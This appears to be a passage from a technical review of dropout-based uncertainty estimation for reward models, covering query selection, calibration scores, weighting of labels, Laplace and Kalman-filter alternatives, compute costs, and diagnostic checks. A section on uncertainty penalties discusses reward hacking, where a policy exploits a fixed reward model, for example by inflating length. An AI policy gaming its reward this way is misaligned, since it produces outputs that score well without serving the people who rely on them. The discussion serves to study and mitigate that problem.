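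Later work makes the choice of responses a plausible explanation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules using an ensemble of small scoring heads. After DPO on the chosen pairs, the model's average score on four benchmarks rose by 0.046 with random pairs but by only 0.016 with the most uncertain pairs. Two rules that favored pairs with a large gap in quality raised it by 0.127 and 0.120. Comparing a promising response with an ordinary one also tends to create such a gap. For training reward models, the most uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones, so the best rule depends on what the labels are for.

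Taking the 32 highest scores at once can also fill a batch with near-duplicates. Melo, Tigas and colleagues found in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) that selecting comparisons by epistemic uncertainty alone produced redundant ones. They added a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen, and needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection on one dataset and 68 per cent fewer on another. Gal is a co-author, but the method uses an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model instead of dropout.

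### Does the spread reflect what the model knows?

Mehta and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on 20,560 *Jeopardy!* questions. For each question, they measured how much the log-probabilities of the correct, incorrect and empty answers varied across masks. The log-probabilities of incorrect answers varied most. Those of correct answers varied less when the model was likely to answer than when it was more likely to abstain. They conclude that the spread is at least correlated with the model's knowledge.

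Greater variation across dropout masks on wrong answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because log-probabilities vary more for unlikely tokens even when the noise is the same. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the first token's logit is higher by 3 under one mask and by 5 under another. The first token's log-probability rises by only 0.04, from −0.05 to −0.01, while the second's falls by almost 2, from −3.05 to −5.01. A model that assigns low probability to wrong answers will therefore show more variation on them. To show that dropout adds information beyond the model's probabilities, a study would have to compare answers to which the model assigns equal probability.

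Another problem is that the published formula for the standard deviation squares the log-probabilities without first subtracting their mean. This is probably a misprint, but if the code did the same, the measure would mostly reflect how unlikely each token is.

### Four methods on the same comparisons

*RewardUQ* compared dropout with three other methods. Two train small heads on frozen features from a language model. The third, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, adapts the whole model, as dropout does. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers.

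| Method | What it trains | Source of the uncertainty | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on frozen features | Differences between heads | 32 billion parameters |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on frozen features | Laplace approximation | 32 billion |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of adapters | Differences between adapted models | 4 billion |
| Dropout | The whole model, by DPO | 20 masks before the output layer | 4 billion |

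The researchers chose each method's settings using UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons. They also trained on the Skywork data, with about 77,000 comparisons, and the Tulu 3 data, with about 273,000. They tested all the models on RewardBench. They started either from Qwen 3, a general language model, or from Skywork reward models, which another team had tuned on about 26 million comparisons. They used dropout and the LoRA ensemble only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation these methods require.

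No method was best in every setting. Dropout and the LoRA ensemble did better than the two frozen-feature methods when starting from the general base. The frozen-feature methods gained most from starting with a Skywork model, whose features already suited the task. The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of base mattered more than the uncertainty method.

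Dropout did better than the ensemble when starting from the general base model, but the dropout model could change its features to fit the comparisons, while the ensemble's features were frozen. The result therefore doesn't show that dropout masks give better uncertainty estimates than separate heads. A fairer test would apply dropout to a small head on the same frozen features as the ensemble.

The hyperparameter settings may also have limited dropout's performance. The search covered dropout rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and selected 0.1 for four of the six base models and 0.05 for the other two. For all six, it selected the highest learning rate and the smallest $\gamma$. Most of these values are at the edge of the search range, so better ones may lie outside it. The optimiser also used no weight decay, so the loss doesn't match the variational objective with a proper Gaussian prior.

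### What the scores test

*RewardUQ* ranks the methods with a score that rewards confident correct predictions and subtracts confident mistakes. It counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. For a model that ranks a share $w$ of pairs correctly, the score is

$$\frac{C_{\text{right}}}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{(1-w) + 0.2w},$$

where $C_{\text{right}}$ and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of all pairs that it ranks confidently and correctly, or confidently and wrongly.

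This score can be higher for a model that expresses no uncertainty. Suppose two models rank 80 per cent of pairs correctly. The first is confident about half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones, so its confidence is informative, and it scores 0.37. The second gives every reward an interval of zero width, so it is confident about every prediction, and it scores 0.40. To guard against this, the researchers first excluded settings with poor calibration on the validation data, but the final ranking still mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty.

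The calibration scores measure how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Expected calibration error groups similar predictions and checks, for example, whether the preferred response wins about 70 per cent of the time when the model predicts 70 per cent. This error was below 0.1 for every method on the two Qwen models that *RewardUQ* examined most closely. A second score, which adds a penalty only when the actual frequency lies outside the predicted bounds, was below 0.01 on the same models.

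A model can do well on both scores without giving useful uncertainty estimates. The test set includes every pair in both orders, so a model that always predicts 50 per cent has a calibration error of zero. The smaller models' predictions did cluster around 50 per cent. The second score detects only bounds that are too narrow. Bounds of 0 and 100 per cent get a perfect score because no frequency can fall outside them.

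Neither score shows whether uncertainty shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The three training sets differ in prompts, responses and labels as well as size, so a change between them could have several causes. Isolating the effect of size would require training on growing subsets of the same data. *RewardUQ* also did not use the estimates to choose queries or train a policy. The researchers left out policy training to keep its complications separate from the quality of the estimates. A method that does well on these tests could still estimate uncertainty poorly for the unusual responses that a policy learns to produce.

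### Weighting comparisons that already have labels

Dropout can also help decide which existing labels to trust. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, wanted a reward model to pay more attention to informative examples and less to mislabelled ones. They ran the model under $N$ masks and measured the variance $u_i$ of its predictions for example $i$. They then compared the average prediction $\bar r_i$ with the label $r_i$, and gave the example a starting weight of

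$$w_i = \exp(u_i - c\,q_i), \qquad q_i = \frac{|r_i - \bar r_i|}{\max_n \hat r_{i,n} - \min_n \hat r_{i,n}},$$

where $\hat r_{i,n}$ is the prediction under mask $n$ and $c$ is a constant. High variance raises the weight, and a large disagreement with the label lowers it. A second stage adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a trusted validation set, with a penalty for moving too far from their starting values.

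The reward model here is trained by regression on numerical ratings of several qualities. These absolute ratings determine the offset in the scores, which the Bradley–Terry model leaves arbitrary, so the spread of a single score is more meaningful here than under Bradley–Terry.

The formula counts the spread twice. Suppose the label is 4 and the average prediction is 3. With 20 masks, predictions that range over 0.5 have a variance of about 0.02, and predictions that range over 2 have a variance of about 0.29. If $c$ is 1, the weights are about 0.14 and 0.81. The model makes the same error in both cases, but the example with the wider spread gets nearly six times the weight. If that spread comes from large contributions to the score rather than lack of data, the method emphasises the wrong examples. The weights also depend on the number of masks, because a larger sample has a wider range.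 Going from 20 masks to 100 lowers $q_i$ by about a quarter.

Trained on 50,000 examples, the resulting 12-billion-parameter model ranked 90.5 per cent of RewardBench pairs correctly. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on at least ten times as much preference data, scored 90.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy on the new reward model, and its responses won 61.2 per cent of comparisons against those of a policy trained on a baseline reward model. These results also depend on the base model, the choice of data and both stages of weighting, so they don't show how much dropout contributed. Zhang and colleagues chose dropout because it is simple and takes little computation, and they note that other Bayesian estimates could replace it.

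### Penalising uncertain rewards

Training a policy for longer against a fixed reward model can worsen reward hacking, a problem called over-optimisation. An uncertainty penalty could slow this, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model with a penalty based on dropout. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists dropout among earlier approaches and uses ensembles or prompts instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) states that both ensembles and repeated stochastic passes require too much computation for large models during online training. It trains one reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward and uses the width of the interval between them as the uncertainty.

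*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that maximising the average reward over random dropout masks is the same as maximising one fixed function, the average itself. The argument comes from image generation but is sometimes relevant to dropout in reward models generally.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs* concludes that the policy can exploit this function just as it exploited the original, and reports that reward functions with dropout rates above 0.95 still led to collapse.

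With dropout only on the last layer, the usual rescaling makes the average score over masks equal to the full network's score, so averaging changes nothing. Subtracting a penalty on the spread of the scores might still help, because the result, though also a fixed function, may be harder to exploit.

The variance formula shows roughly what such a penalty would do. Suppose two responses both score 10, the first from a single feature that contributes 10 and the second from ten features that contribute 1 each. At a dropout rate of 0.1, their standard deviations are 3.3 and 1.1, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 6.7 for the first response and 8.9 for the second. The penalty would help if the policy had learned to inflate one feature, such as length, but it would do little against an exploit that raised hundreds of features slightly. It would also lower the score of a good answer whose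 reward came mainly from a single feature for correctness.

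## Costs, checks and alternatives: when dropout is a reasonable baseline

Researchers who use dropout to estimate reward uncertainty often choose it because it takes little memory or computation. How much it saves depends on which layers it masks, how many items need scores, and whether the rest of the network is frozen.

### What each method costs

A reward model has a body, which turns a response or state into features, and a head, which turns the features into a score. The table compares five methods. In it, $K$ is the number of ensemble members, $M$ is the number of dropout masks, and $d$ is the number of features in the last layer.

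| Method | Training runs | Storage | Work to score one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of full networks | $K$ | $K$ networks | $K$ passes through the whole network |
| Ensemble of heads on one frozen body | $K$, heads only | One body, $K$ heads | One pass through the body, $K$ through the heads |
| Dropout throughout the network | 1 | One network | $M$ passes through the whole network |
| Dropout on the last layer | 1 | One network | One pass through the body, $M$ through the head |
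| Laplace approximation on the last layer | 1, plus a pass over the comparisons | One network and a $d \times d$ matrix | One pass through the body, then a formula |

In a language model, nearly all the computation is in the body. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 trillion operations for a 500-token response. If the last layer has 4,096 features, applying 100 masks to it adds about 800,000 operations, or one ten-millionth of the total. The matrix for the Laplace approximation has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. One copy of the model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so an ensemble of five takes up 80 gigabytes.

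Dropout throughout the network can take more compute than an ensemble. Suppose a model trains once through 1,000 comparisons, then scores 10,000 responses. Each comparison has two responses, and training on a response takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so one training run is equivalent to about 6,000 passes. An ensemble of five takes 30,000 passes for training and 50,000 for scoring. Dropout throughout the network, with 30 masks, takes 6,000 for training and 300,000 for scoring, nearly four times the ensemble's total. Dropout on the last layer takes 6,000 for training and 10,000 for scoring, a fifth of the ensemble's total, and the Laplace approximation takes only 2,000 more than that. If training goes through the comparisons ten times instead, the ensemble and full-network dropout take about the same compute.

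Dropout saves almost no compute over an ensemble when the body is frozen, because the features of all 12,000 responses need computing only once and five small heads then add very little. Last-layer dropout takes much less compute than an ensemble only when the body also has to be trained, and in that case a last-layer Laplace approximation takes almost as little.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) also points out that a person has to wait while the algorithm works out the next query. The teachers in the Hopper experiment judged 900 pairs of clips in under an hour, an average of less than four seconds per pair, so they could have judged at least 15 pairs in the time taken by a minute of retraining. An ensemble's extra computation would matter much less to someone comparing two long essays, who might need several minutes for each pair.

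### Rankings and absolute scales

*RewardUQ* lists studies that use reward uncertainty to choose comparisons, penalise or discard uncertain rewards, and optimise for the worst case. These uses require different properties from the uncertainty estimate.

Choosing queries from one pool with one trained model requires only a ranking, so an error that multiplies every pair's spread by the same factor does little harm to scores based on variance or votes. Information gain is more sensitive because it depends on the spread relative to the fixed noise in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose leads are normally distributed, and one pair has an average lead of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while another has an average lead of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their information gains are about 0.0013 and 0.0009 nats. Multiplying both standard deviations by 50 raises the gains to about 0.45 and 0.54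 nats, so the second pair now ranks first.

Discarding the most uncertain tenth of a dataset requires only a ranking of the examples by uncertainty. Discarding every example above a fixed threshold, or subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward, requires estimates on the right absolute scale. For example, two responses might have rewards of 8 and 7 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 7 and 6.5, so the first response scores higher. If both standard deviations are three times too large, the results are 5 and 5.5, and the second scores higher.

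One can tune the penalty on held-out data, but the tuned value is right only for the amount of data used in tuning. In the one-feature example, dropout's standard deviation should be multiplied by 1.8 after 10 labels and by 0.16 after 1,000. Stopping rules and exploration bonuses have the same problem, and an exploration bonus never fades if the standard deviation doesn't shrink.

Safety bounds must meet an even stricter requirement, because a 95 per cent lower bound has to lie below the true reward 95 per cent of the time, including for the unusual responses that a policy learns to produce. Human labels record preferences, not true rewards, so they can test only bounds on the probability of a preference. Very wide bounds pass this test easily, so width matters as much as coverage.

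### A Laplace approximation on the last layer

Once the body's features are fixed, fitting the last layer to comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features. Let $\delta_i$ be the vector of differences for comparison $i$, $\hat p_i$ the predicted probability that A wins, and $1/\ell^2$ the prior variance of each weight. The Laplace approximation gives the weights a Gaussian distribution with covariance

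$$C = \Big(\ell^2 I + \sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

and a new pair with differences $\delta$ has a lead with variance $\delta^\top C\,\delta$.

In the Laplace approximation, every comparison adds a term to the sum, so the variance falls in the directions that the comparisons test. A feature that no comparison has tested keeps its full prior variance. Last-layer dropout has neither property, because its variance depends on the trained weights and contains no sum over the data. The Laplace approximation still leaves out uncertainty about the features, which the network body may have learned from the same comparisons.

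Cercola, Capretti and Formentin used this approximation in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* to choose which responses to compare. They applied it only to a head with about 512 weights, which requires a matrix with about 262,000 entries. A matrix for the 6 million weights they fine-tuned would have 36 trillion entries.

The method draws a set of weights from the Gaussian and picks the candidate response with the highest reward under those weights. It then picks a rival by balancing uncertainty about the winner against the rival's strength. The setting $\alpha$ controls this balance, with only uncertainty counting at 0 and only strength at 1.

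The experiment used Pythia with 70 million parameters, and another reward model in place of a human annotator. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 56.1 per cent when trained on randomly chosen pairs and 57.7 to 59.7 per cent with the five settings of $\alpha$. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 54.9 per cent and 58.7 to 63.5 per cent, but these came from a single run.

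These gains are encouraging but uncertain. The random baseline did worse with two and a half times as many labels, which suggests chance had a large effect. The best setting in the larger test was $\alpha = 1$, which ignores uncertainty when choosing the rival. Sampling the weights still brought some uncertainty into the choice of the first response, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty estimate helped. Cercola and colleagues did not test dropout.

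*Reviving The Classics* (2025) also supports working with the last layer. Classical experimental design selects the measurements expected to reveal the most about a model's parameters, and the paper applies it to the last layer of a reward model. It reports strong and stable performance across several datasets and base models.

### PreferenceEKF and a direct test of dropout

Zhou and Biyik developed PreferenceEKF, which updates a Gaussian distribution over reward functions after every answer without retraining the network. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. In PreferenceEKF, the hidden quantity is the network's weights, and the measurements are the teacher's answers.

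Even a small network has thousands of weights, so the method tracks only 200 combinations of them:

1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Find the 200 main directions in which the snapshots differ, and allow the weights to move only in those directions.
3. Start with a Gaussian over these movements, centred on zero.
4. Draw 100 sets of weights, choose the pair with the highest information gain, and ask the teacher about it.
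5. Update the Gaussian with the answer and return to step 4.

For the update, let $C$ now be the covariance over the 200 directions and $h$ the gradient of the predicted probability that A wins. If the label is a single number, 1 or 0, with assumed noise variance $v$, then

$$C_{\text{new}} = C - \frac{C h h^\top C}{h^\top C h + v}.$$

Each answer therefore narrows the distribution in the direction that the query tested, even if the teacher has answered the same query before. The method also adds a variance of 0.0001 in each direction before every update, so the distribution never narrows completely.

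The narrowing is also approximate. An answer's true variance is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.25 for an even pair, but the method uses 0.07 for every pair. By the formula above, one answer about an even pair counts as much as 3.6 answers should. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings, so PreferenceEKF needs some tuning too.

The experiment compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods on 12 control tasks, running each task with 12 random seeds and 60 queries. Unlike the study by Shin and colleagues, it included a dropout network trained on random queries. The score is the area under the curve of test-comparison log-likelihood against number of labels, normalised for length. The table gives each method's score relative to PreferenceEKF with active queries, calculated from the reported differences.

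| Method | Random queries | Active queries | Gain from active queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| MCMC on the last layer | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble of five | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Laplace on the whole network | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Dropout | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.02 |

Dropout was the only method whose active queries scored lower than random ones on average, though chance could easily explain the difference. Dropout already trailed PreferenceEKF by 0.22 with random queries, so most of the gap between them comes from how well the models learned the preferences rather than which queries they chose. The ensemble, by contrast, led dropout by only 0.06 with random queries and by 0.20 with active ones, so most of its lead came from better queries.

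Using more masks didn't reliably improve dropout's predictions. In a separate test with three seeds, its final log-likelihood was −0.77 with 5 masks, −0.72 with 100 and −0.63 with 150, with no clear trend in between. A model that gives every comparison a 50 per cent chance scores −0.69, so dropout was little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. An ensemble of five scored −0.52, and PreferenceEKF scored −0.22 with five samples.

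The test probably did not show dropout at its best. Zhou and Biyik tuned PreferenceEKF's noise settings, but they used a dropout rate of 0.3 in every experiment and report no search over other rates. The hidden layers were also small, at 64 units, so losing 30 per cent of the network's connections may have made it hard to fit the preferences at all.

Last-layer MCMC did almost as well as PreferenceEKF, which suggests that last-layer uncertainty is enough for these tasks. The Laplace approximation did poorly, but it covered the whole network and used a very tight prior, so its result is not evidence against a last-layer version.

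In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, PreferenceEKF was faster than dropout. It took 12 minutes with active queries, about a fifth of the ensemble's time, while last-layer MCMC took 13 hours. Dropout was slower because it retrained all its weights on all the data after every answer. When they cut the other methods' training to match PreferenceEKF's, dropout, the ensemble and the Laplace approximation all failed to fit the preferences.

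They also trained policies on the learned rewards. These policies performed about equally well despite the large differences in log-likelihood, and they roughly matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. With labels from many human annotators, no method fitted the preferences well and none benefited from active queries. PreferenceEKF's single Gaussian suits one teacher with consistent preferences. Nobody has shown that PreferenceEKF works for reward models the size of a large language model.

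### Checks before trusting the spread

A few checks can show whether dropout's spread is good enough for a particular use. Each takes minutes or hours with a small network or a frozen body.

One check is to retrain with every comparison included four times, keeping the weight penalty and the number of gradient steps the same. If the copies were independent answers, the exact posterior's standard deviation would fall by about half where the data outweigh the prior. If dropout's standard deviation stays the same, it is unsuitable for stopping rules or uncertainty penalties. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random starts will usually fail too, so a failure is not a reason to switch to one. A last-layer Laplace approximation passes because the copies multiply the sum over the data that it uses to compute uncertainty.

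One useful check is to plot the spread of the lead, meaning the difference in score between the two options, against the number of labels. This involves training on nested sets of, for example, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 comparisons and measuring the spread on the same test pairs, some of which resemble the training data and some of which do not. In a simple model, ten times as much data narrows the posterior by a factor of about 3.2. It is a good sign if the spread falls on familiar pairs and stays wide on unfamiliar ones. If it is equally flat on both, it does not reflect the amount of data. The average size of the lead is also worth plotting, because information gain can fall just because the scores have grown.

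One way to test dropout-based query selection is to train the same dropout network on an equal number of random comparisons. If it does as well, the selection isn't helping. The next step is to train an ordinary network, without dropout, on each set separately. If the dropout-selected set gives better results there too, the queries themselves are better. If it helps only the dropout network, the benefit is specific to that model.

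One check is to compare dropout with the sum of squared differences in the variance formula for last-layer dropout. This sum needs no masks and takes a single pass through a network trained without dropout. If it selects equally useful queries, the masks and dropout training add nothing. An even simpler score ignores the trained weights and uses only the distance between the two items' features.

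Neither score accounts for earlier answers. In the earlier example of two pairs with 1,000 and 10 labels, feature size would rate both pairs equally, as dropout did. With a weak prior, the Laplace variance would be about 100 times larger for the pair with 10 labels. If the Laplace score chooses much better queries than dropout, a likely reason is that dropout has no term for past data.

One way to check whether there are enough masks is to draw two separate sets from the same trained network and count how many of the top 50 pairs appear in both lists. If few do, more masks are needed. If the lists agree but the queries still do no better than random ones, more masks won't help. When testing different dropout rates, the rate should change during training as well as when sampling masks, or the ranking of pairs by votes will barely change. If results depend heavily on the rate, the labels used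 to tune it should count towards the labelling budget.

Dropout can be checked against a small ensemble, and five heads on the same features are usually enough for a first look. If both methods yield mostly the same pairs, dropout is an adequate substitute for ranking. Where the lists differ, the teacher can label a few dozen pairs from each. Training two otherwise identical models, one on each set of labels, can then show which set improves accuracy more.

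### When to include dropout, and how to report it

Dropout is a reasonable baseline when the reward model already uses it to prevent overfitting, the masks are confined to the last layer or the network is small, and the spread is only used to rank candidates within one round. The pool should also contain varied pairs, with near-copies of answered ones removed. If the body is frozen, a Laplace approximation or an ensemble of heads takes little more compute. The Laplace approximation responds better to missing data, and the ensemble allows more varied reward functions. Dropout is a poor choice for stopping rules, safety bounds or reward penalties unless its spread has passed the checks on growing data and the bounds have proved reliable on new comparisons.

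Random queries are a more important baseline than dropout. Selecting them takes no computation, and they matched or beat queries selected using dropout in most of the control experiments by Shin and colleagues and by Zhou and Biyik.

A report of a dropout result should give the dropout rate, say whether it is the probability of dropping or keeping a unit, and name the layers it affects. It should also give the weight decay and how it changes as labels accumulate, the number of masks, and whether both items in a pair shared each mask. Spreads should be for score differences, since raw scores include arbitrary offsets. The report should also include results from the same dropout network trained on random queries, the variation between training runs, and the total computation, including any search for a good rate. "Spread across dropout masks" is a more accurate name than "epistemic uncertainty"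 until the spread has passed the checks on growing data.
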